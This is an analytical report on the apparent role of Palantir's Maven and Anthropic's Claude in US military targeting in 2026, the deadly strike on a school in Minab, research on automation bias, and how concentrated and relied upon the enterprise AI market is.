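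Once a target such as the warehouse passes vetting, planners need a bomb heavy enough to get through the roof, an aircraft within range and an estimate of the harm to people nearby. Maven's "AI Asset Tasking Recommender" proposes a munition and an aircraft or other platform for each target. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that, according to senior US officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven to help choose weapons in Iran and to identify top-priority targets. Software could do much of this matching before language models existed, by calculating from range, stocks and expected damage. A language model might explain a recommendation in plain English, but there is no public evidence that Claude did so.

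A military lawyer advises whether the warehouse is a lawful target, whether the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage, and whether the rules of engagement permit the attack. Maven can display the no-strike zones, which helps only if they are complete and current. A language model could find the relevant rule or summarize a long target file. The lawyer would then depend on the summary to include any fact that counts against the strike. Whether lawyers worked this way in 2026 is unknown.

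The decision to attack belongs to a commander authorized to approve that kind of strike. Palantir says people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets, and Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* reports a similar assurance from the military. Both statements leave out how long commanders spent on each target, how many they rejected and whether they approved whole lists at once.

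Pilots and other forces then carry out the strike. Lauren Kahn, the former Pentagon official, said Claude had no connection to weapons. The D.C. Circuit described a fully autonomous use in which the model could identify a target by itself, determine that the conditions for an attack were met and launch the weapon. Anthropic refused to allow this, and nothing public suggests that US forces used Claude for it.

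Finally, analysts assess whether the strike destroyed the missiles and whether to attack again. Image recognition can help compare pictures from before and after the strike, and a language model can summarise incoming reports. The Post reported that AI tools evaluated strikes in Iran, again without saying what Claude contributed. A second strike needs a commander's approval, like the first.

### Venezuela and Iran

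The D.C. Circuit wrote in an April 2026 order that the Pentagon began using Claude "in connection with various military operations" in 2024 (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy, *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026). Most public information about particular operations comes from anonymous sources.

US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in early January 2026. The Wall Street Journal reported on February 13 that the military had used Claude in the operation, through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to The Straits Times' *US used Anthropic's AI model Claude during the Venezuela raid, WSJ reports*. Anthropic said it could not comment on any specific operation, and the Pentagon declined to comment, according to Fox News' *AI tool Claude helped capture Venezuelan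 dictator Maduro in US military raid* (2026).

Later evidence makes the report more credible. One of the Post's sources also said that forces had used Claude in the raid, and the D.C. Circuit described a dispute over whether Anthropic's contract terms barred Claude's use in an overseas operation. However, RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) points out that the identification of that operation as the Maduro raid came from press reports that Anthropic had submitted to the court. The ruling therefore confirms the dispute but is not independent evidence of which operation it concerned. Claude might have summarised intelligence on Maduro's movements or done something much less important.

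Anthropic may not know what Claude did either. A person familiar with the matter told Fox News in February that the company could see classified use of Claude, but the California court later found that Anthropic could not directly see how the Pentagon uses it. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he didn't know what role Claude had played in a strike on a school in Minab, Iran (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school*).

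The war with Iran began on February 28, the day after President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude. US and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Stanley later said that Maven had helped the US military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Mazol linked the growth in Maven's users to the war.

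Named officials have publicly described Maven's role, so the evidence for it is good. Claude's role is less certain. The Soufan Center (2026), a security research organisation, noted in early March that the details were not public and inferred that Central Command had probably run Claude inside Maven. A few days later, the Post's three sources said directly that it had. The Journal and the Post both reported that Claude helped identify targets, though they may have shared some sources.

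The number of targets is weak evidence of whether the campaign worked. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that militaries use these systems mainly to generate as many high-value targets as possible. He thinks leaders have confused speed and scale with victory. Nearly nine months after the war began, Iran was still attacking US forces in the region and the few oil tankers that risked passing through the Strait of Hormuz. Former officials told O'Connor that the systems had largely done what their makers programmed them to do.

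### A thousand strikes in four hours

Shyam Sankar of Palantir said in October that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it in four hours with AI. Stan (2026), in *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*, reported the comparison from a television interview.

If the 50 planners each worked ten eight-hour days, they spent 4,000 hours on the plan, or four hours per strike. The new figure works out very differently:

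4 hours × 3,600 seconds ÷ 1,000 strikes = 14.4 seconds per strike

Sankar is thus claiming a thousandfold reduction in labour, or more if the planners worked longer days. Sankar, who sells the software, did not publish a test or describe the tasks he was comparing. The four-hour figure might come from a real operation, an exercise or an estimate.

Sankar was talking about planning, so the figure of 14.4 seconds, even if accurate, doesn't measure how long anyone spent deciding whether a building was a legitimate target. A planner can start with a list of targets that other people found and vetted months earlier, and work out which aircraft should attack which target, with what weapon and in what order. Software could do much of this for all 1,000 strikes at once.

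If vetting a target takes an analyst one hour, which may be too low for a difficult case, vetting a thousand targets takes 1,000 hours, or two and a half eight-hour days for 50 analysts. The planner's four hours bring the total to 1,004, so cutting planning to four minutes would reduce the total by only about 0.4%.

The figure doesn't show that the vetting was careful, either. If the targets came straight from software and the planner was the first person to look at them, each may have received little more than 14.4 seconds of human attention before approval. To rule this out, the Pentagon would need to publish how many people vetted the targets and how long they spent. Sankar says that AI is not "picking the targets", and he may be right if he means that a person makes the final choice. But officials have said that Maven identifies top-priority targets, and the order of a long list affects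 which ones people examine first.

Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, the director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said in March that Maven could generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. That is the software's speed and doesn't include human review. The Army's 18th Airborne Corps reportedly used about 20 people to match the targeting output of a 2,000-person cell from the 2003 Iraq war, a hundredfold reduction in staff. This comparison covers more of the targeting work than Sankar's and shows a much smaller gain, though much besides AI has changed since 2003.

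At Whitworth's rate, Maven could have produced 13,000 recommendations in 13 hours. US forces took 38 days to strike that many targets. Aircraft, munitions and the time people needed to review and approve each strike are more likely to have slowed them than a shortage of recommendations. Stanley has said the war showed a need for better information on munitions stocks.

Faster planning also lets staff revise a plan more often. Sankar said in March that planners could now make 30 attempts instead of perhaps one and end up with a more accurate plan, according to Fox News' *Palantir executive says AI enabling rapid battlefield planning*. At four hours each, 30 attempts would take one person three 40-hour weeks, compared with two weeks for the old method. A staff that did this would save labour and get a better plan, but it would finish later unless several people worked in parallel. Revising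 the plan also doesn't correct the intelligence it is based on, so if the missiles left the warehouse last year, all 30 versions could still send an aircraft there.

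## Do people catch the systems' mistakes?

On the first day of the Iran war, US missiles destroyed a primary school in a building that had once belonged to a naval base. US intelligence records still listed the site as military. Several people could have caught the error before the launch, and one analyst had noticed it years earlier. The Pentagon has not released its inquiry, and most of what the public knows about the strike comes from anonymous officials who spoke to Bloomberg. The Los Angeles Times published Bloomberg's account as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*.

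### From naval compound to school

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab, southern Iran, stood fewer than 100 yards from a naval installation of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Livingstone (2026) reported in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*. Satellite images from 2013 show the building and the base in one compound. By 2016 a fence divided them and the school had its own entrance, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. A 2018 image shows brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings on the ground. Anyone could have bought these pictures, and the school operated openly.

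A US intelligence analyst noticed the changes as early as 2019, but nobody corrected the database entry for Minab before the war. The analyst had recorded the changes in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database, from which planners draw their targets. The Defense Intelligence Agency maintains a database of thousands of potential enemy locations, and each entry has an agency responsible for keeping it current. *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), a Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, cites a person familiar with the process who said that the Minab entry was probably the responsibility of either the Defense Intelligence Agency itself or the intelligence staff of US Central Command.

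So a person had caught the mistake at least six years before the strike, but that made no difference. Better analysis of satellite pictures, by a person or a machine, would not have helped unless the finding reached the database. Software that searched both systems might have helped.

The databases did contain a more general warning. CNN reported in July that some Iranian target records were marked as outdated and in need of review, and that senior commanders approved strikes anyway. According to Straight Arrow News's summary, two of CNN's sources gave "expediency" as the reason and said the decision contributed directly to the strike on the school. The decision looks worse if few records carried the warning, but the number is not public. If it was only one in fifty, commanders could have set those targets aside for a day with little effect on the attack. If it was most of them, the warning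 would have been little use for deciding which sites to check first, and heeding it would have meant postponing much of the attack.

### A thousand targets in a day

The Trump administration had ordered an overwhelming assault, which hit more than 1,000 targets on the first day. Officials involved in the inquiry told Bloomberg that this order shortened the time for finalising targets. Planners had added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the war, though the school may not have been among them. A former senior defense official told the Post he would be surprised if the site had not already been on a list, because the US had spent decades preparing for a war with Iran. Three people who know the vetting process said older targets may not have been rechecked.

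The site was still classified as a Revolutionary Guard facility when it was entered into Maven, which included it among the recommended targets for the first day. Staff had previously spent hours preparing such lists and working out how each target served the operation's aims. People involved in the inquiry said Maven reduced much of this work to several minutes. The speed may not have caused the error, because comparing a target with the operation's aims is a separate task from checking whether the building is still a base. But if staff had spent hours on the list, one of them might have looked at a picture of the site.

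After a drone strike in Kabul killed 10 civilians in 2021, the Pentagon built up teams of specialists who would normally have had a reason to look for mistakes. They mapped the civilians around a target, estimated how many might be present and suggested less dangerous ways to attack. About 200 people once did this work, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the number by roughly 90%, and Central Command's team went from ten people to one. Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, reported that current and former officials thought the program would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm over the past year.

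No one from these teams reviewed the Minab site. Bloomberg's sources blamed both the cuts and a decision to leave the team out of planning, so a fully staffed team might have missed the school too. The workload would have been heavy in any case. At ten minutes per target, one person would need about 21 eight-hour days to review a list of 1,000, and ten people would need just over two days. Such reviews had become routine but were not mandatory, and it is unclear whether one would have saved the school. I think a review probably would have raised questions if the reviewer had opened a recent image, since the soccer pitch and the separate entrance were visible from above.

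Some people at Central Command expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. The officials who described the inquiry could not explain where this expectation came from. It may have led staff to assume, when no alert appeared, that the intelligence had been checked.

### The strike and the count of the dead

The missiles hit between 10:30 and 11:30 a.m., during the school week. A fact-finding mission set up by the UN Human Rights Council studied satellite images, videos and weapon fragments. It also interviewed 73 people for its September report, which covers other events in Iran as well. The mission concluded that two munitions struck the school a short time apart, according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026). The first hit the lower floor, and the second hit the upper floor, where children had moved. The mission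 found that the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a missile that was aimed at the base next door and missed.

Counts of the dead range from 156 to 182. The UN mission counted 157, including 123 children, and Minab's prosecutor counted 156, including 120 schoolchildren, according to *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026). Amnesty International's figures match the prosecutor's. The highest count, 168 children and 14 adults, comes from one version of the Iranian state media figures. Other outlets citing the same state media give 168 as the total, so somebody may have mistaken a count of all the dead for a count of the children. There has been no final accounting, according to *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, an Associated Press report in Gulf News.

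### What part did the AI play?

No public evidence shows that a language model chose the school as a target. It is unknown whether Claude was involved at all, and Anthropic's chief executive has said he doesn't know. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg said some personnel relied too much on the AI "embedded in" Maven. That phrase could mean image recognition, software that ranks targets, a language model such as Claude, or all of these.

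Maven could have recommended the site without any AI. The Revolutionary Guard's navy was high on Central Command's list of priorities, and the database listed the building as belonging to the Revolutionary Guard. An ordinary filter for that category, or a careful officer with a printed list, would have found it. The bad record therefore explains the target better than any flaw in a model does. The software may still have contributed to what followed, because a tidy ranked list can look more thoroughly checked than the records behind it.

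Palantir told Bloomberg that it is "not responsible for the underlying data" or for finding faults in the intelligence, and that no evidence shows its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for the data, but added that users often come to understand such tools differently from what the contract says. Palantir can be right about its legal duty and still have sold a system whose users misunderstood an important limit. It is not publicly known whether Palantir warned them about that limit.

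Others put the responsibility on the people who approved the attack. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that AI had helped with targeting but that he believed a human made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). He was not reporting a finding, but his belief fits US procedure, in which a three-star commander usually gives approval.

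The UN mission also blamed human choices. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the US had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack. It considered the failure to verify the target reckless, not merely negligent, because US forces knew there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building. A White House spokesperson accused the Human Rights Council of "spouting unserious nonsense for decades", and the State Department said it gave the findings no credibility. US officials had not answered the investigators' three letters, so the mission had to infer what American planners knew.

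Accounts differ on what those planners believed. *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, says the mission found that the US acted on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. One of the Post's sources said the building was on the list as a factory, and another mentioned an arms depot nearby. These accounts could all be partly true. An old record might explain why the building was on a list, and a new report about a commander might explain why it was hit that morning. In that case, someone handled new intelligence about the site shortly before the strike and still didn't find out that it was a school.

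The CNN and Bloomberg reports also suggest different mistakes. If commanders saw warnings about old records and overrode them, they trusted the databases too little, at least on that point, whereas staff who assumed that Maven would catch old records, if any did, relied too much on the software. Different people may have made each mistake. Maven's convenience may also have kept staff who worked mainly in it from seeing the warnings stored in the databases.

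### The unpublished inquiry and the changes to Maven

Within a week of the strike, the first two stages of the military's standard damage assessment indicated that the US was probably responsible, according to Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. Analysts normally review all the relevant intelligence in a third stage, but by early July nobody had ordered it. A US official said a separate inquiry, led by a general from outside Central Command, was meant to replace that stage. Cohen's sources disagreed, and one said the two could have run at the same time.

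The general submitted a report in April, and Central Command kept it. Cohen reported that only a handful of officers could read what the people involved in the strike had told investigators, although commanders were still attacking Iran and might have used those accounts to avoid similar mistakes. In May, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told Congress that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile.

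In October, advisers to Hegseth told some Pentagon staff that the report on the Iran school strike would not be published until after the November 3 midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A House defense bill would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completion. The Pentagon did not release the report before the elections. On November 22, 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), which draws on an article in The Atlantic, still listed the causes of the strike as unexplained.

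Central Command has nevertheless changed its procedures. It worked with Palantir and the Pentagon's Maven office to make dozens of changes to the software, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which summarised another Bloomberg report. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Staff also use more public information about civilian activity around a site and follow stricter rules for refreshing old targets before a strike. A person familiar with Palantir's work told Bloomberg that the new checks had already caught some anomalies. That is encouraging, but it is hard to judge how well the checks work without knowing how many errors they missed.

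The new checks give Maven roughly the function that some staff had wrongly assumed it had. They could also encourage people to look less carefully themselves. Suppose reviewers working alone catch half of all stale targets, so half get through. Now add software that catches 80%, and suppose the reviewers relax so much that they catch only a tenth of what remains:

20% missed by the software × 90% missed by reviewers = 18% get through

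With these invented numbers, the software is still far better overall. The danger is in the cases it cannot detect, such as a clinic that opened last month and has no website or recent image. The relaxed reviewers would miss 90% of these, up from 50%. Maven also cannot correct the military's official databases, so an error it flags could return in another system unless a person fixes the record.

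### How experimenters measure automation bias

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. One of the largest experiments on it in a military setting is *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024) by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, the former Pentagon official who explained how isolated Claude was on the classified networks. Horowitz and Kahn recruited 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia.

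The participants tried to identify aircraft. After answering, some received advice that the experimenters said came from either an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answers. The experimenters also varied how competent they said the adviser was. Switching to the adviser's answer indicated reliance, so the researchers could compare how much participants with different levels of knowledge about AI relied on AI and on people.

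People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Reliance also depended on the difficulty of the task, general trust in AI and how the adviser's competence was described.

If soldiers behave the same way, a short introduction to AI could lead some who are suspicious of it to trust it too readily. That is a concern for a department that gave a chatbot to 3 million people within months. But the participants were members of the public looking at pictures, with no lives at stake and no training in target vetting. The experiment also predates the use of language models in military planning, and their fluent explanations may persuade people in ways that a bare label does not.

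There seems to be no published experiment in which targeting officers or intelligence analysts check the work of a current language model. The nearest evidence comes from other professions. In 2025, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan for the paper *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from OpenAI's GPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

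Doctors given error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and those given advice with planted errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. Only half the cases contained an error, so if both groups did equally well on the others, bad advice lowered scores on the affected cases by about 28 points. The doctors could ignore the model and use other resources. The sample is small, and a model that is wrong in half the cases is much worse than current ones. But a lower error rate might make people check even less, because they would rarely find a mistake.

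An earlier experiment resembles the Minab case in one respect. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues, in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), gave GPT-4 to some of 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. In one task, a spreadsheet looked complete, but interview notes contained details that changed the answer. About 84% of the consultants without AI answered correctly, compared with 60% to 70% of those with it. Today's models would probably solve the task. The consultants at least had the notes, whereas the planners of the Minab strike had no link to the analyst's remarks from 2019.

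### Haste, easy successes and a new model

Checking takes time, so people in a hurry have a reason to do less of it. Stephen Rice and David Keller, in *Automation Reliance Under Time Pressure* (2009), found that people depended more on an automated aid when they had less time. This can be sensible, since a reliable aid is better than a rushed guess. Siddharth Swaroop and colleagues studied people solving logic puzzles in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2024). They found that the effect of time pressure varied with the kind of help people got and how much they already tended to overrely on AI.

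The Minab inquiry adds evidence from a real operation, because officials named the compressed schedule as one of the causes. We can't tell from the inquiry how much the schedule mattered, since the attack also involved bad data and fewer specialists. I still give this evidence considerable weight, because with another week staff could have updated the old records that were already marked in the databases.

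Past success weakens checking in a different way. In *Automation Failures on Tasks Easily Performed by Operators Undermine Trust in Automated Aids*, Poornima Madhavan, Douglas Wiegmann and Frank Lacson (2006) gave people an aid for detecting targets. When the aid missed targets that were easy to see, people trusted it less and disagreed with it more often on hard cases. They kept more of their trust when it failed only on hard cases. An aid that gets all the easy cases right can therefore earn people's trust on hard cases, where they are least able to notice its errors.

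Many entries on a target list are easy to get right. Most entries for runways and missile bases will be correct even if they are ten years old, because these sites are rarely converted to civilian uses such as schools. An analyst who checks 200 such entries and finds no errors has learned little about the few buildings whose use has changed, but may well approve the next entry faster.

Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh (1993) observed a similar decline over time in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced 'Complacency'*. Their participants flew a simulated aircraft while an automated system monitored it for malfunctions. After about 20 minutes, people whose system had stayed equally reliable throughout, whether at a high or low level, were much worse at noticing its failures than people whose system had varied in reliability. Participants noticed failures very well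 when monitoring was their only job. This suggests that officers who also choose weapons and plan routes will catch fewer mistakes than someone who only checks. That was one advantage of having a separate civilian-harm team.

Evidence about language models is weaker but supports the same conclusion. For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues surveyed 319 office workers and collected 936 examples of how they used AI. Workers who had more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking. The survey relied on workers' own descriptions at one point in time, so it can't establish that confidence caused them to think less critically.

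Replacing a model can make mistakes harder to catch, even if the new model is better. Over months, people learn where a model tends to go wrong. An analyst might know, for example, that it mixes up two Iranian units with similar names, and always check those. The replacement may get the names right but misread dates, which she has stopped checking. In *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), Gagan Bansal and colleagues let people learn when a simple AI adviser was wrong, then replaced it with a more accurate one that made different errors. The people and the AI together could do worse than before, because the users followed the new adviser in cases where they had learned to trust the old one.

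That experiment used online workers and an adviser whose errors followed an artificially simple pattern, so the size of the effect in a military headquarters is unknown. A large improvement in the model could also outweigh the lost experience. The effect can't explain the Minab strike, because President Trump had ordered agencies to stop using Claude only the day before, and its removal from the classified networks had not begun.

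### Is a person's approval enough?

Admiral Cooper said in March that humans "will always make final decisions" about what to shoot and when. There are good reasons for this rule. Unlike software, a commander can meaningfully weigh a warning that no database contains, refuse an order and face trial for a crime. If the Pentagon let software launch weapons itself, an incorrect record could lead to an attack that nobody was in a position to stop.

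But how well human approval catches mistakes depends on what the approver knows. Human Rights Watch (2026) noted that US forces had improved their process in recent years by using several sources of intelligence, consulting advisers on the civilian environment and confirming that a target was military before approving it. Unlike a signature alone, these steps give a commander independent reasons to doubt a record.

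A rough calculation shows why independence matters so much. Suppose 10 of 1,000 targets are out of date, and an analyst, a lawyer and a commander review them in turn. If each looks at separate evidence and catches half of the errors that reach them, about one bad target gets through:

10 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.25

If all three reviewers read the same database entry, which says "naval facility", they may catch none of the 10 mistakes. The paperwork would still show three human approvals for every target, just as it would if they had checked separate sources. A fourth reviewer would help only if that person checked a different source, such as last month's satellite image.

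Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven in its early days, told the Post that the biggest challenge is feeding current and accurate data into a model. He also said that as the pace of war increases, targeting staff need checks that can catch mistakes before they kill civilians. At Minab, a human very probably made the final choice and the children still died, so the lesson seems to me to be more about data and checks than about whether a human or a machine decided.

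The design of the review can make people more careful. In *To Trust or to Think*, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) tested several methods, including one that asked people to decide for themselves before seeing the AI's answer. These methods reduced overreliance more than adding an explanation to the AI's advice did, but people rated the most effective designs worst. Military staff under time pressure, such as those who need 1,000 targets by morning, would have even more reason to dislike these designs.

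The Pentagon could measure how well its reviewers catch errors by slipping records it knows are outdated into the target lists for an exercise and counting how many they reject. Airport security services run a similar test by projecting images of fake weapons onto X-ray screens. Running the exercise once with a week to review the list and once with a day would also show how much less accurate reviewers are when rushed.

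## How dependent are large companies on the same providers?

Anthropic earns far more from companies than from governments. Government contracts bring in less than 1% of its annual revenue, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*, a Reuters report on the company's stock market prospectus. Almost all the rest comes from businesses and individual subscribers. Surveys and sales figures mostly record who uses the models and what they pay, so it is harder to establish how much a large company would lose without its provider.

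### How many firms use AI

The Census Bureau surveys a representative sample of US businesses every two weeks. Between mid-December 2025 and early May 2026, 17% to 20% used AI and 20% to 23% expected to be using it within six months, according to its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Larger firms were more likely to use AI. Your AI Reference (2026), a website that summarised the Bureau's review, gives 37% for firms with at least 250 employees and 32% for those with 100 to 249. Use was highest in the information sector, at 39.7%, followed by finance and insurance, at 33.9%.

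These numbers cover every kind of AI and don't show whose model a firm uses. They are also hard to compare with earlier ones. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked whether a firm used AI in "producing goods or services", and it now asks about "any of its business functions" (Federal Reserve, 2026). A manufacturer that used a chatbot only to write job adverts could have answered no in October and yes in December without changing how it used AI.

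Most firms are tiny, so the share of firms using AI understates how common it is at work. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that 18% of firms used AI around the turn of the year, or 32% when firms were weighted by number of employees. In a separate survey of individuals, about 41% reported using generative AI for work in November 2025, according to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026). The two surveys use different methods, which may explain the gap. Some employees may also use chatbots without the knowledge of whoever fills in the Census form, in which case their firms depend on AI somewhat more than they realise.

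Ramp, which provides corporate cards and handles invoices, can see which AI providers its customers pay. Anthropic passed OpenAI in April 2026, when 34.4% of these customers paid Anthropic and 32.3% paid OpenAI, The Decoder (2026) reported. By August, 43.8% paid Anthropic, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*. These figures can only describe Ramp's own customers, although Ramp presents them as shares of US businesses. Anthropic can't have 44% of American firms as paying customers if no more than about a fifth of those firms use any AI.

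Ramp's data may also miss some of the largest buyers. A bank can buy Claude through its existing account with Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The cloud company then bills the bank, so the spending would probably look like an ordinary cloud expense on the bank's books. Alba, Torrence and Day (2026) reported in *Anthropic relies on rival Google, Amazon, Microsoft for 48% of revenue* that sales through these cloud companies made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023.

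Anthropic's own figures are better evidence on large customers. In its *Form S-1* (2026), the registration statement it filed in October before selling shares to the public, Anthropic had to disclose its finances in detail for the first time. More than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months, according to The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026). Over 1,900 of them had brought in at least $1 million, and about 250 at least $10 million. Anthropic also reported net revenue retention of about 900%, which means that the customers it had a year earlier were now paying about nine times as much in total.

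### What the models do in a company

According to InterCapital, an investor's blog, business customers use Claude most for software engineering, followed by analysing financial documents, legal research and customer support. The blog is a weak source, but Anthropic also attributed part of its growth to its coding agent, Claude Code.

An insurer might use a model for all of these. When one of its programmers describes a fault in the claims website to a coding agent, the agent reads the relevant files and revises the code until it passes the insurer's tests. A second programmer then reviews the change. If the agent stopped working, the programmers could fix the fault themselves, but next month's release might be late.

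The insurer's lawyers need to find every supplier contract that limits liability for floods. A model searches 5,000 contracts and returns 140 with the clause marked, and the lawyers read those. They would have to sample the other 4,860 to estimate how many it missed. In customer service, a model looks up the policy, answers routine questions and passes difficult ones to a person.

OpenAI sells GPT-6.2 Astra for work such as helping a finance team value a smaller rival, where the model has to choose the right figures from the rival's reports before it can fill in a spreadsheet and draft a memo. On a benchmark made from real spreadsheets and reports, Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly in all five attempts, according to OpenAI's results in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). It got the other 37.5% wrong at least once, so an analyst who runs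 it a single time still has to check the numbers.

Agents can also run a process from beginning to end. OpenAI advertises agents that fill in online forms, update customer records and do research. The insurer could have an agent handle a new claim by examining the photographs, checking the policy, asking the customer for a missing receipt and proposing a payment. Losing this agent would disrupt the insurer more than losing the coding tool, because payments could stop the same day and staff would have to open each file to work out how far the agent had got.

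Anthropic may use AI models more extensively than any other company. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) reports that Claude models wrote 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026, and that its average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Code volume is a poor measure of useful work, since longer programs aren't necessarily better. But a company that relied this heavily on another company's model would be in serious trouble if the service ended.

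### How concentrated is the market?

The most complete figures on each provider's share of corporate use are old. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic lays the groundwork for $300Bn IPO* (2025) put Anthropic at 32%, OpenAI at 25% and Google at 20%, without naming a source. The figures match an estimate that the investment firm Menlo Ventures published in mid-2025. Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic’s IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI’s* (2025) lists Menlo as one of Anthropic's backers, so Menlo benefits if customers and investors think Claude is leading the market. The shares also measure use, which can differ from spending because providers charge different prices.

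Economists often summarise such shares with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of every company's percentage share. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and a hundred equal companies score 100. Squaring gives large companies more weight. The three known shares give:

32² + 25² + 20² = 1,024 + 625 + 400 = 2,049

The remaining 23% adds almost nothing to the index if many small suppliers share it, and 23², or 529, if a single company has all of it. The index is therefore between 2,049 and 2,578, about the same as in a market split equally among four or five companies. The US government's 2023 merger guidelines treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

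Menlo's interest in Anthropic matters less here than one might expect, because the index doesn't depend on which company leads. If Menlo overstated Anthropic's share by ten points that belonged equally to OpenAI and Google, the true shares would be 22% for Anthropic, 30% for OpenAI and 25% for Google, and their squares would still add up to 2,009. But if the ten points belonged to many small providers, the big three would contribute only 1,509, and the market could fall below the threshold. Undercounting small suppliers and open-weight models would therefore be a more serious error than overstating Anthropic's share at the expense of OpenAI and Google.

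The shares have surely changed since. Anthropic's revenue was nearly $4.6 billion in all of 2025, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026), and $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Any company with more than about 42.4% of a market raises the index above 1,800 by itself. Ramp's 43.8% doesn't show that Anthropic has that large a market share, because a firm that pays two providers counts towards both, so the percentages can add up to more than 100.

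Coding does appear to have passed that point. PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026), a note for investors, puts Claude Code's share of corporate coding at 54%, which alone contributes 2,916 to the index.

Regulators designed the 1,800 mark for judging mergers, and the index doesn't measure how easily customers can leave. If programmers could change tools in an afternoon, a provider with half the market would have little power over them. There are signs of competition. OpenAI set the standard token prices for GPT-6.2 Astra 20% below those of the previous Astra, and it says the new model had more than twice Claude Fable 5.2's pass rate on a legal benchmark, at about a sixth of the cost. But cheaper Chinese models had not visibly reduced business use of OpenAI or Anthropic, according to Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*.

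In another respect, the index makes the market look safer than it is, because it counts Anthropic and Google as separate suppliers. Anthropic runs Claude partly on Google's chips, and Google sells Claude through its cloud. An insurer that bought Gemini through Google's cloud, with Claude as a backup, could lose both at once.

### Could firms do without the models?

Zapier, which sells software for automating office work, asked 500 US executives how dependent their companies were on AI suppliers. The answers suggest that 47% of enterprises would stop functioning properly if their main AI supplier shut off its service the next day, according to ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026). In the same poll, 27% of enterprises relied on AI suppliers for nearly all their operations.

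These numbers are too high to describe large American companies as a whole. Only 37% of firms with 250 or more employees told the Census Bureau that they used AI at all, and firms that don't use AI can function without it. Zapier probably surveyed heavier users than average, or executives who counted any disruption as a failure to function "properly". Zapier also has a commercial reason to publicise worries about being tied to one AI supplier, because it sells to companies that want to connect many products.

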